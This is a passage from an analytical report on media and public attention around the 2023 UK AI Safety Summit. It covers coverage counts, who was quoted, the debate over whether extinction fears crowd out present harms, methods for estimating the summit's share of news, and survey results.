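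The organizers' record of the resulting coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 numbered entries: 39 digital items, two news agencies and eight broadcasts. They include the Financial Times, the Daily Mail, Bloomberg, Sky News Arabia and the BBC's main evening television bulletins. That is a lot of coverage for a letter, but the list is the campaign's own account of its success, and the organizers say the digital items only "mostly" refer to the letter or the press release.

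The links show that some entries are copies. ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and a manufacturing trade site ran the same Associated Press story, and the agency also has its own entry, so the story is counted four times. Africanews, TRT World and the Economic Times of India share another headline, and CNBC and a local NBC station share most of a third. Without these repeats, at most 43 entries remain. Judging by their headlines, a few of those have little to do with the letter. One is about the G7's code of conduct, and another is about who would attend the summit with Elon Musk. The record undercounts some of the radio coverage, however, because a single entry stands for eight regional BBC stations.

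Its dates are also slightly inconsistent. The heading gives the period as 30 October to 6 November 2023, but one link leads to a Guardian column from 16 November. The organizers also report 4,600 unique visitors to the letter's website "as at 6 November 2024". They probably meant 2023, but 2024 is possible because someone evidently added to the record after the first week. In either case, the letter had fewer than 100 visitors for each entry in the log. Most people who came across the letter must have done so through a sentence or two in a story about the summit.

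At least two outlets, Computer Weekly and Verdict, devoted long articles to the letter. Most of the larger outlets in the record were covering the summit anyway, and without the letter they would presumably have quoted some other critic, or none. The letter therefore probably changed the content of the coverage more than it increased the amount. The few stories devoted to it do belong in the summit's excess coverage, since the letter would not have existed without the summit.

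### The AI Fringe as a source of interviews

The largest of the side events was the AI Fringe, which ran from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library in London. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) describes it as completely independent of the summit and open to communities that discussions of AI had historically left out. Government and industry also took part, so it would be wrong to count it as a protest. Donelan gave the opening speech, and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, also spoke. The AI company Faculty called itself a "proud founding partner" in *The first AI Fringe* (2023). Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture, praised the Fringe in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) for putting Google DeepMind next to small groups such as the Public Law Project, which monitors the British government's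 use of AI.

The Fringe was easier for journalists to cover than Bletchley Park, where they were stuck in a media centre, because its experts were in central London and free to talk. Gina Neff of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge made four broadcast appearances in two days, which Neff (2023) recounts in *AI Safety Summit Diary*. On 31 October she gave interviews at the Fringe to Swedish public television and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation. The next morning she discussed AI-generated images of child abuse on BBC Radio 4's Woman's Hour. Later that day she appeared on LBC, after the presenter had interviewed a technology minister, and told the presenter that the concerns most people care about were not on the summit's agenda. In the diary, she also credited the summit with important work in looking ahead to safety problems.

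Other groups organized their own events around the date. The Citizens held a "People's AI Summit" on the Monday. Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to the Fringe to watch the discussions, and at the end of the week they made seven recommendations. On the summit's opening day, Chatham House published *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Swali, 2023), which argued that decision-makers could not put abstract existential risks ahead of everyday harms.

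People who feared extinction also timed their campaigning to the summit. The Existential Risk Observatory held talks on the eve of the summit. The AI Safety Communications Centre had a poll ready in which 83 percent of Britons wanted companies to prove that AI systems were safe before releasing them. Yoshua Bengio signed a letter that called for an international AI safety treaty and mentioned the approaching summit as an occasion to discuss one, according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*. Reporters could therefore find people who thought the government was too worried about catastrophe, or not worried enough, often within a few miles of each other.

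### Who got quoted

Bell's remark about tech bros was about who got seats at the summit. Luba Kassova, who studies gender equity in news, made a similar complaint about the press in a Guardian article that Simon Fraser University republished. Writing in late November 2023, just after OpenAI had fired and rehired Sam Altman, she concluded that a handful of white Western men were explaining AI to everyone else.

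Kassova had data to support part of this. Her consultancy, AKAS, analysed pronouns in a large database of online news and found that English-language outlets had quoted men 3.7 times as often as women in that year's stories about AI (roughly 79 percent men). Altman was also mentioned twice as often as 42 prominent women in AI combined. The quotation figure would be more informative with a comparison, because men may also dominate quotations in stories about finance or football. It doesn't measure race, and it covers most of a year, so it can't show whether the summit affected the imbalance.

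There is more evidence about technology companies' share of the coverage. O'Rourke cites a group called Rootcause, which analyzed about 1,000 articles and found that companies were by far the most quoted and no civil society voice made the top 25. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 67 percent of the people quoted in New York Times AI stories worked in commercial technology, while civil society supplied only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned. The pattern predates ChatGPT. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research on the British media from 2018, when industry provided 33 percent of the sources, almost twice the share of academics.

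The British and American percentages aren't evidence of a rise, because the researchers counted different outlets in different ways. But companies had the largest share or close to it in three separate counts, so that part of the complaint looks sound. The summit week may have been unusual, since ministers and presidents had far more to say about AI than usual, and unions rarely appear on the evening news to discuss algorithms. None of the counts isolates that week, so it is still a guess that politicians received some of the coverage that usually goes to company executives.

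### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The critics' main objection, which predated the summit, was that future AI risks were drawing attention away from present ones. In a June 2023 editorial, the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, disputes the editorial.

Oliver Marsh, who leads technology research at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, applied the objection to Bletchley Park. He argues in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that governments can shift power by choosing whom to pay attention to. Organizations that study catastrophic risk already have money, links to technology companies and a subject that journalists like. People wrongly denied welfare payments by a computer have none of these, and they become even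 less visible when a government supports those organizations.

To show how unequal the two sides are, Marsh compares the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the European Union in a year with the roughly €2 million that one of the main funds for civil society work on AI spends on advocacy. The gap is real, but the companies were lobbying on many issues, from privacy to competition. It doesn't follow that talk of extinction created or widened the gap.

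He also claims that reporting on the summit largely repeated its emphasis on frontier risks, and that even critical reporters treated the technology as unstoppable. He gives no count. He may be right about the emphasis on frontier risks, since several of the nine stories from that week compared earlier adopted the government's focus on the most advanced systems. But none of the nine centred on extinction, so he may be wrong about how much attention the coverage gave to that risk.

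Another version of the objection concerns motive. Peta Masters of King's College London suspected the leading developers of overclaiming what their products can do "while simultaneously hyping the dangers", so that governments would leave decisions to them. Some companies might well gain from this. Strict safety rules cost a large firm less, relative to its income, than a small one, and warning that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. But not all the largest companies talked this way. Shortly before the summit, Clegg compared the clamour about AI to the "moral panic" over video games in the 1980s. Meta let outsiders download its models, and rules written for dangerous systems could have stopped this. Clegg therefore had as clear an interest in calming fears as other executives had in raising them, but these motives aren't evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

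The organizers replied that somebody had to do this job. Donelan said on a Politico podcast that there had been no in-depth international work "solely on the Frontier". When the government set out the summit's scope, it said it did not mean to minimize bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international processes and national policies could handle them better. This division of labour is sensible if the other work is being done, which the critics doubted. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale", and Bunz complained that Britain had fallen behind in building a national framework for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a statement in which civil society groups asked governments first of all to enforce the laws they already had.

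Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford and one of the few academics at the summit, initially sided with the critics. In *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (Margetts, 2023), she wrote that the narrow focus on existential risk had lowered her expectations, and that she disliked hearing speakers repeat that science fiction had become science fact. By the end, however, she considered the agreement on testing "definite progress". She argued that someone should research how likely existential risk is, whatever one believes about it.

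### An experiment on readers

The dispute depends largely on whether attention is a fixed quantity. If it is, every story about extinction takes the place of one about discrimination. But a frightening headline may instead make people more interested in everything AI could do wrong. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

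Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result later. They assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

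Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate risks also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. If attention were a fixed quantity, these ratings should have fallen. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

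In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment didn't reproduce the drop, and it deserves more weight because it had more participants. But only the second experiment included British participants, and the published averages don't separate them from the others, so the replication can't rule out a small distraction effect in Britain, where the summit took place.

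On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about existential risk, the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That overstates the experiments, which are good evidence against only one version of the claim, in which a reader frightened by extinction stops caring about bias. Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

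The experiment's design also limits what it can show about readers. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, whereas the British public had been reading such stories for months. By 2024 the control group had lived through those months too, so the experiment compared people who had heard of AI extinction with people who had just been reminded of it. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a newspaper editor has one front page and a minister has a limited number of officials, so both have to choose which dangers to prioritise.

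*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The evidence on governments from the week of the summit is mixed. The British agenda put frontier risks first, but Biden's order and Harris's speech both gave present harms plenty of attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. Politicians had clearly heard the objection, though funding enforcement would be harder.

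In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, while concern rises when the subject is jobs or mental health. They work for or with advocacy organizations that want a better message, so they have a stake in the findings. If they are right, campaigners against present harms have less to fear from competing warnings about extinction than they thought.

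Testing the claim about editors would require counting stories about present harms in the same outlets before, during and after the summit. If coverage of extinction risk crowded those stories out, their number should have fallen in the first days of November. The organizers' own record, though flawed, gives some reason to expect the opposite. It shows that large newsrooms carried complaints about hiring and firing by algorithm in a week when the government wanted to talk about frontier AI.

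## How much of the attention the summit itself caused

Daily counts from before, during and after the summit would also show how far it raised coverage of AI as a whole, but nobody seems to have published any. Researchers have built several collections of news articles that include the first days of November 2023, but they were studying what the press wrote about AI over months or years, and none of them estimated what it would have written without the summit. The evidence supports a rough range for the summit's share of the coverage, but not a single figure.

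### The counts that include the summit

The closest thing to a measurement is a chart by Xian and colleagues of the number of articles on each topic per week from November 2022 to November 2023. They assigned 4,031 articles to a topic called "regulation and security", and its curve includes the week of the summit. But they give no weekly figures, and they explain surges in February and May without mentioning Bletchley Park. They offer the dataset on request, so another researcher could count the articles from the summit week.

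About 50 weeks passed between ChatGPT's release and the end of the collection on 18 November 2023. If all 4,031 articles came from those weeks, the average was about 80 a week, of which about 15 were British (734 in total). The true averages are a little lower because the collection begins in 2018. With 15 British articles in a normal week, chance alone would sometimes produce 22 or 23. A summit that raised British coverage by half could therefore go unnoticed in this series, but a tripling should stand out.

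The way Xian and colleagues found and sorted the articles might make even a large rise look smaller than it was. They searched for "large language model", its abbreviation and the names of models such as ChatGPT, so they missed any report on the Bletchley Declaration that used none of these terms. The loss is probably only partial, because many reporters mention ChatGPT to remind readers what AI is.

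A program then grouped the articles into 100 clusters of similar text, and the researchers gave each cluster a single topic. They put one cluster, with the keywords "labour", "political" and "conservative", under politics. A story about whether the summit would help Sunak may therefore be counted as politics instead of regulation. The regulation topic also includes clusters about phishing and data security, which the summit was unlikely to affect. Both choices would make any peak in regulation coverage in the first week of November look smaller.

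The second series is a timeline of the phrase "AI safety" in English-language news, taken from the Nexis database. Nerlich published it in *AI safety*, a May 2024 post on the blog Making Science Public. She writes that the topic "exploded" shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and that the British government was the first to "ride this wave". Her account places the wave well before the summit, as does the other evidence. She doesn't give the numbers behind the chart, so the amount of coverage the summit added cannot be calculated.

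Nerlich also points out that the phrase has no fixed meaning. People use it about trains, cars, medicine and finance, and some of the specialists she has in mind worry that it is expanding to cover everything from nuclear weapons to workforce skills. The summit may have changed how journalists used it. After the British government put "AI safety" into the names of a summit and an institute, a reporter who would have written "AI regulation" in May had a reason to write "AI safety" in November, which would raise the count even if the number of stories stayed the same.

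Published search data are no better for the summit weeks, but they give some measure of the wider wave of interest in AI. Google Trends gives only relative volumes, so *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compared searches about AI with searches for familiar things. In the three months after ChatGPT's release, Americans searched for it more than for Taylor Swift, though only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle. Worldwide searches about AI had roughly tripled in less than a year, from about the level of searches for dinosaurs to about the level of searches for birds.

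In February 2023, searches about AI alignment were about as rare as searches about colonizing the moon. They had roughly quadrupled in two years, but Stewart couldn't tell from the graph whether ChatGPT had affected them. Although these figures predate the warnings of that spring, they are a reason not to assume that interest in AI and interest in its dangers rose together. A baseline for one therefore can't serve for the other.

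Repeating Stewart's comparison for late October and November would be easy. Wikipedia's page views would be even better, because they are daily counts of actual visits. GDELT and Media Cloud, two large databases of online news, could supply daily article counts. If anyone has published such figures for the summit, they are not widely known.

### From a baseline to a share

With daily article counts, one could estimate how much coverage the week's events added. If O is the number of articles observed and B is the baseline without any of those events, the excess coverage is E = O − B and the events' share of all coverage is E/O.

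In an invented example, the baseline for the ten days around the summit is 1,000 articles about AI, and newsrooms publish 2,500. The excess is 1,500 articles, or 60 percent of the total. Of these, 800 are only about the summit, 300 only about the executive order, 250 about both and 150 about neither. The 800 summit articles are 32 percent of all 2,500, and adding the 250 that also discuss the order raises the figure to 42 percent. The summit's share is therefore between 32 and 42 percent, depending on how much of the shared coverage is attributed to it.

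This range is based on what the articles are about, which isn't always what prompted them. Some of the 150 articles about neither event might be reports on a new product that happened to come out that week. Others might be pieces on AI in schools that an editor commissioned because AI was in the news. If the summit prompted all 150, its share could be as high as 48 percent.

The 300 articles about the order are harder to attribute. If the White House would have issued the order in mid-November without the summit, then the summit caused those articles to appear in these ten days but added none over the whole autumn, because newsrooms would have published them two weeks later. The same applies to coverage of any spending announcements that the British government held back for the week.

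In practice, nobody could pick out the 1,500 excess articles, since nothing distinguishes an extra article from an ordinary one. A researcher would have to sort all 2,500 by subject and compare each group with its usual size. This might show that the summit displaced other stories about AI, since a technology reporter who spends two days at Bletchley Park isn't writing about a new chatbot during that time. If ordinary AI coverage fell from 1,000 to 900 articles for this reason, the week's events produced 1,600 articles but raised the total by only 1,500. The smaller figure is the right measure of how much more the press wrote about AI, and counting all the articles about the events would overstate their effect.

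Uncertainty about the baseline has a limited effect on the estimate when the peak is high. With a baseline of 800 instead of 1,000, the events' share in the example is 68 percent, and with 1,200 it is 52 percent. But if newsrooms had published only 1,250 articles, the share would be 20 percent with a baseline of 1,000 and 4 percent with a baseline of 1,200. The evidence on coverage in September 2023 is so thin that an error of a fifth in the baseline is quite possible, so a small peak would be very hard to tell from no peak.

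A researcher could check the result by making the same calculation for every ten-day period from June to early October 2023, measuring each period's excess over the surrounding weeks. An excess of 35 percent for the summit would mean little if several of these ordinary periods reached 30 percent, but it would be fairly strong evidence that the summit increased attention if none exceeded 10 percent. The periods should contain the same days of the week as the summit period, because newsrooms publish less at weekends, and should leave out the days on which the government announced the summit and its venue.

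### Why the event and the wave do not simply add up

It is tempting to divide the coverage into a part that came from the summit and a part that came from the wave of interest after ChatGPT. The trouble is that each probably made the other more newsworthy. These invented counts of articles per day show what happens in such a case:

| | Without the event | With the event |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wave | 10 | 15 |
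| With the wave | 100 | 250 |

The event adds 5 articles a day without the wave and 150 with it. The wave adds 90 without the event and 235 with it. When both are present, coverage rises from 10 articles a day to 250, an increase of 240. The event alone accounts for 5 of these and the wave alone for 90. The other 145 appear only when the two occur together, so they can't be attributed to either one separately.

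The wave also makes the event's effect proportionally larger. Without the wave, the event raises coverage by half, from 10 to 15. With the wave, it raises coverage two and a half times. Something like this is plausible for Bletchley Park. By November 2023, many newsrooms had reporters who followed AI, their readers knew what ChatGPT was, and the presence of Musk and the heads of the AI companies was enough to justify sending a photographer. Editors are also more likely to run a story when they see a rival lead with it.

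The evidence for a similar effect in American politics is better. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared the front page of the New York Times with hearings in Congress from 1996 to 2006. More stories on a topic led to more hearings on it, but each extra story had a larger effect during a "media storm", a sudden and very large surge in coverage. They explain this partly by politicians watching one another and rushing to the same issue. The study covers how politicians respond to the news, not how newsrooms respond to events, so it supports the idea only by analogy.

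One way to divide the 240 articles between the event and the wave is to average what the event adds if it comes first (5) and if it comes second (150). That gives the event 77.5 articles and the wave 162.5. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 for sharing out what a group of people gain by working together. Its advantages are that the shares add up to the total and that neither the event nor the wave gets all the credit for their joint effect.

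The average mixes two situations, one with the wave of interest in AI and one without it, and only the first existed in November 2023. The summit's effect is therefore the difference between 250 and 100 articles, which is 150 articles, or 60 percent of that day's coverage. The figure of 5 applies to a government considering such a summit in a year when nobody is interested in AI.

### What could distort a count of the summit week

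Because the summit's official name includes "AI safety", a search for that phrase also picks up mentions of the event's name. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (Meyer, 2023), a Fortune report on the opening day, uses the phrase in the headline, in the caption under a photograph of Musk and in the first sentence, but in the last two only as part of the event's name. If the British government had called the meeting the Frontier AI Summit, a search for "AI safety" would miss many of the reports on it, even though the press would have written just as much.

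Excluding the words "AI Safety Summit" doesn't fully solve this. Meyer's report would still match because of its headline, while an equally relevant report with a different headline would be excluded. It is better to choose search terms that journalists were already using in the spring, such as "artificial intelligence" near "risk", "danger" or "regulation", and to use them throughout, so that stories about the summit are selected by the same criteria as stories from July.

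The long build-up also makes the days just before the summit a poor baseline, even though they are the most obvious one, because they already include coverage of Sunak's speech, the previews and the executive order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that newsrooms publish 100 AI stories a day until 25 October, 180 a day from the speech on 26 October to the end of the month, and 350 a day during the two days of the summit. Against the earlier level, the excess over these eight days is 980 stories. A researcher who takes the six days before the opening as the baseline and counts only the summit itself will find an excess of 340, missing about two thirds of the total.

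Walgrave and colleagues had less reason to worry about this in their study of Congress. They searched the news and found that the American media almost never announced hearings in advance, so a coming hearing was unlikely to have caused the stories before it. The British government, by contrast, had been publicizing the summit since June, so stories from before 1 November are not evidence that press interest arose independently of the summit.

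Monthly totals are even less suitable. They split the week in two, with Sunak's speech and Biden's order in October and the summit and Harris's speech in November. November also includes the OpenAI crisis, which began when the board dismissed Sam Altman on the 17th, and the first anniversary of ChatGPT on the 30th. A monthly chart might therefore show a record November to which the summit contributed little. The OpenAI crisis also leaves only about two weeks after the summit that could serve as a baseline.

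*Google Trends Data*, a note on method from OECD.AI, the OECD's site on AI policy, points out that the heights of British and American curves can't be validly compared, because Google Trends sets each country's own peak to 100. The scores also depend on the dates chosen. A week that scores 100 on a chart of autumn 2023 could score 20 on a chart that runs to 2025, even though the number of searches that week is the same.

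The note also distinguishes search terms from "topics", which combine different spellings and languages under one label. The exact term "AI safety" may therefore produce a different curve from a topic on the same subject. OECD.AI also reports that Google leaves out topics with a score below 1, so a real rise in searches about AI risk could be too small to appear next to something as popular as ChatGPT.

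Some movements in the data have no obvious cause. Google search scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and returned to their earlier trend the next day. The European Commission's AI Office opened a consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems on 6 June, a day too late to explain the rise. Automated queries or changes in how Google samples or sorts searches could produce such a jump. If Sunak's summit had taken place in the first week of June 2025, a researcher might well have credited it with the whole increase. Anyone who finds a rise in the first week of November 2023 should therefore check whether it also appears in page views or article counts.

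Other news also limited the room for coverage of the summit. The war between Israel and Hamas had begun on 7 October and was still the main international story. In Britain, Dominic Cummings, once Boris Johnson's chief adviser, gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry the day before the summit opened. The inquiry took up political reporters' time and part of the evening news, leaving less of both for the summit. Newspaper websites have no fixed size, so competing news probably reduced the summit's prominence more than it reduced the number of articles about it.

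The war also affects the baseline. Suppose it pushed AI coverage down from 100 stories a day in September to 80 in October, and newsrooms published 200 on the opening day of the summit. A September baseline gives an excess of 100 stories, and a mid-October baseline gives 120. The October figure is better because the war would have happened with or without the summit. However, neither figure shows how much attention the summit would have received in a quiet week, which may have been much more.

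Walgrave and colleagues allowed for crowded news by calculating how concentrated the front page was, on a scale from 0, where every topic gets an equal share, to 1, where one topic takes up the whole page. A researcher could do the same for British front pages in October and November 2023, then compare the summit with other scheduled events from similarly crowded weeks.

### Whether the summit was a media storm

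In 2014 the political scientists Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave proposed a test for what counts as a media storm. Coverage of the subject has to reach at least two and a half times the previous week's level, take up at least 20 percent of the front page, and last for at least a week. In eleven years of the New York Times, 112 stories met all three criteria, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hurricane Katrina and the shooting at Columbine High School.

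The front-page requirement is the hardest for the summit to meet. The New York Times printed 31,034 front-page stories in those eleven years, or about 54 a week, so a storm needed about 11 in a week. The paper would have had to run that many about the summit while also covering a war. Nobody has published a count, but it is safe to assume that this didn't happen. A British tabloid with only two stories on its front page would have needed three in a six-day week, which is more plausible but still a lot for a meeting about AI.

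Whether the summit passes the other two parts of the test depends on which date counts as the start of the story. If coverage began with Sunak's speech on 26 October and ended with the Musk interview on 2 November, it lasted eight days, which is just long enough. There was less to report in the week before the speech, so an increase of 150 percent over that week is possible. If the story began on 1 November, the increase would be smaller, because the previous week already included the speech and the order. The summit itself lasted only two days, so coverage would also have had to continue for five more days without anything new happening at Bletchley Park.

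The summit was also shorter than a typical media storm. *Understanding news story chains using information retrieval and network clustering techniques* (2018) cites the 2014 study's finding that such "mega stories" last around 15 days on average and make up just over 11 percent of all news coverage. Even by the most generous dating, the summit lasted about half that long.

So the summit was almost certainly not a media storm, at least in general newspapers. It could still have been a media peak, since a peak only has to stand well above the weeks around it. Walgrave and colleagues call the thresholds for a storm "somewhat arbitrary", and a test that Hurricane Katrina passes wasn't designed for a two-day meeting. Still, someone who only glanced at the front pages that autumn would have known about the war and might easily have missed the summit.

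The first part of the test is useful even without the other two. If coverage rises to two and a half times the baseline, as in the invented example with 2,500 articles, the excess is 60 percent of the total. If coverage doubles, the excess is half. An event can therefore account for most of the coverage in a period only if it more than doubles the usual amount.

### How large the summit's share could have been

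The work of Xian and colleagues makes it possible to turn this rule into rough limits. Articles on regulation and security made up 31 percent of their British articles and 16 percent of the whole collection. If the events of the summit week raised only the number of such articles and left all other AI coverage as it was, the excess would be as follows:

| Rise in regulation and security stories | Share of those stories that is excess | Share of all British AI stories | Share of all AI stories in the collection |
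|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the usual number | 50% | 24% | 14% |
| Three times | 67% | 38% | 24% |
| Five times | 80% | 55% | 39% |

The share of coverage that the week's events caused depends heavily on the subject being measured. If stories about regulation and security tripled, the events caused two thirds of British coverage of those subjects but little more than a third of British coverage of AI. For the events to account for half of all British AI stories, stories about regulation and security would have had to rise to more than four times their usual number. In the collection as a whole, they would have had to rise to more than seven times. Regulation and security are only part of AI coverage, and newsrooms kept writing about products, share prices, schools and jobs during the summit.

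These percentages depend on the sample. The 31 percent comes from articles that mention language models, and it already includes whatever the summit added in November. A different collection might put the usual share at 20 or 40 percent, but it would have to be very different to reverse the conclusion that the summit week probably added only modestly to AI coverage worldwide.

Coverage of the open letter against the summit gives some reason to doubt that the rise in Britain was tiny. Over about a week, the letter's organizers logged at most 43 distinct items that mentioned their campaign or something close to it. Roe and Perkins had counted 195 headlines about AI and chatbots in British outlets in May, or about 44 a week. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the organizers' log includes foreign outlets and broadcasters, while Roe and Perkins counted only headlines that matched their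 search terms. Still, if one letter about the summit appeared in that many items, the summit as a whole must have produced a good deal more than a few extra stories.

The evidence against an enormous rise is weaker. Xian and colleagues don't mention the summit week among their surges, which would be strange if coverage had reached five times its usual level. But their search terms missed part of the summit's coverage, and they may have picked clearer cases.

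It therefore seems most reasonable to guess that regulation and security stories in Britain rose to between two and four times their usual number. The week's events would then account for about a quarter to a half of all British AI coverage while they lasted. Some of this excess was due to Biden's order and, less clearly, to Harris's speech. If the summit caused two thirds of the excess, it accounted for between 16 and 32 percent of British AI coverage. The two thirds is an assumption, and so, to a lesser extent, is the range it applies to. In the United States, where the order was the bigger story, the summit's share was almost certainly lower.

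All of these figures apply to the week or so around the summit and would shrink quickly over longer periods. In the first invented example, 1,500 excess articles made up 60 percent of the coverage over ten days. With the same baseline of 100 articles a day and no other events, they would make up a third of the coverage over thirty days and about 4 percent over a year. The summit may well have been the main reason a British newspaper wrote about AI on 1 November. But it can only have accounted for a small part of the coverage in the twelve months after ChatGPT's release, even if it doubled or tripled coverage while it was on.

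## How attention fell afterwards, and what later summits drew

The summit closed on Thursday, 2 November 2023, and after Sunak's conversation with Musk that evening, the British government had no more big announcements about the summit to make. Coverage continued into the following week, when ministers made their statement to Parliament and think tanks published their assessments. Without daily counts, the speed of the decline can only be inferred.

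Newsrooms probably lost interest in the open letter against the summit within days. Apart from one Guardian column, the organizers' log of the letter's media appearances stops on 6 November. They may have stopped looking, but campaigners have good reason to keep collecting coverage for as long as it appears.

Coverage of the summit is unlikely to have lasted much longer, because the government had made all its scheduled announcements. Governments had signed the Declaration, companies had agreed to testing, and the next summit was six months away. It was still unclear whether companies would hand over their models, but reporters could not find out until there were new models to test.

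Such a decline can be described by its half-life, the time it takes for coverage above the baseline to fall by half. Fourteen days passed between the end of the summit and 16 November, the last day before a crisis at OpenAI dominated AI news. By then, about 4 percent of the excess would be left if it halved every three days, and 38 percent if it halved every ten days. Daily counts could therefore confirm a fast decline but would show only the first part of a slow one, because coverage of the crisis would obscure the rest. Those fourteen days also include other AI news, such as OpenAI's first developer conference on 6 November, where it presented a new model.

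### The crisis at OpenAI

On 17 November, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been at Bletchley Park two weeks earlier. Altman had five to ten minutes' notice. Microsoft, one of the company's largest investors, soon offered him a job, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and by 22 November he was set to return as chief executive.

Newsrooms could not have prepared for Altman's dismissal, but it was in some ways easier to cover than the summit. The story had a famous man at its centre, and something new happened almost every day. The Columbia Journalism Review (2023) pointed out that the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without explaining what this involved, and compared the affair to an episode of the satirical television series Silicon Valley. Its article, published four weeks after the summit, was illustrated with a news agency's photograph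 of Altman there on 2 November.

Worldwide Google searches for "OpenAI" then reached their highest point of the period from September 2022 to June 2024. Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024* (2024) gives a score of 100 for the week "ending" 19 November, higher than during an earlier surge around April 2023. The peak came after the summit, but the exact week is uncertain because 19 November was a Sunday, and Google Trends normally labels a week by the Sunday on which it begins. If Statista misread the label, the peak week was 19 to 25 November, which includes Altman's return. If it didn't, the peak week included only the first three days of the crisis.

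Some people who searched for "OpenAI" only wanted to open ChatGPT, not to follow the news. Such searches probably explain part of the general rise since 2022, but they don't explain well why searches peaked suddenly in the week of the crisis. The new products from the developer conference may have contributed a little to that peak.

*Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*, a short post from The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, shows a similar pattern on American television. Altman's removal produced the year's largest burst of cable coverage of him or OpenAI. Business channels had covered them more than general news channels, except for Fox Business, which mentioned them about as often as CNN did.

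Neither measure allows a direct comparison with the summit, because both track one company and its chief executive, and a report on the Bletchley Declaration need not mention either. They do show that attention to AI was still high in the second half of November. If interest had collapsed after the summit, a personnel dispute at a single firm would be unlikely to have set a record two weeks later. The dispute also weakens any claim that AI needed a government event to lead the news.

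Television coverage of OpenAI also fell. *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (The GDELT Project, 2024), published on 13 April 2024, less than five months after the crisis, showed the decline in a timeline. Yet in late May Brigitte Nerlich wrote on the blog Making Science Public that AI safety was "the new black" and was everywhere. The two observations are compatible, because GDELT looked at one company on television, while Nerlich looked at a phrase in a database of English-language news. She was also writing in the week of the second AI summit, when governments were again using the phrase constantly.

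### What surveys found before and after the summit

The British government's survey of attitudes to data and AI comes closest to measuring public opinion before and after the summit. The research company Savanta interviewed 4,225 adults online from 11 to 23 August 2023, ten weeks before the summit, and 4,947 from 15 July to 16 August 2024, more than eight months after it. In both years it also telephoned a small group of people who hardly use the internet.

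The 2023 results show how far awareness of AI and worry about it had spread before the summit, although the government announced them afterwards, on 6 December, in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The tide is changing* (2023). According to the full results in the Centre's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, 95 percent of people had heard of AI and 66 percent thought they could explain it at least partly. The feelings they most often expressed were "scary", "worry" and "unsure". Many recognized existential risks from AI, which the Centre attributed to the visibility of the subject in the months before the interviews. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* adds that 45 percent feared AI would take people's jobs and 34 percent feared humans would lose control of it.

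Awareness of AI was already at 95 percent in August, so the summit could hardly have raised it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) again reports nearly universal awareness and mostly negative associations with AI. The larger change was in use, with six in ten people having used a chatbot in the previous three months.

Opinions about AI's effect on society probably did not change much between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, although the reported figures differ widely. For 2023, UKAuthority reported that 14 percent expected a positive effect, 25 percent a negative one and 58 percent a neutral one. In 2024, around four in ten expected a positive effect and three in ten a negative one. A different question, or a different way of grouping the answers, is a much more likely explanation than a near tripling of optimism within a year. Even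 with identical questions, the surveys could not isolate the summit's effect, because they were almost eleven months apart, and the OpenAI crisis and a British general election took place in between.

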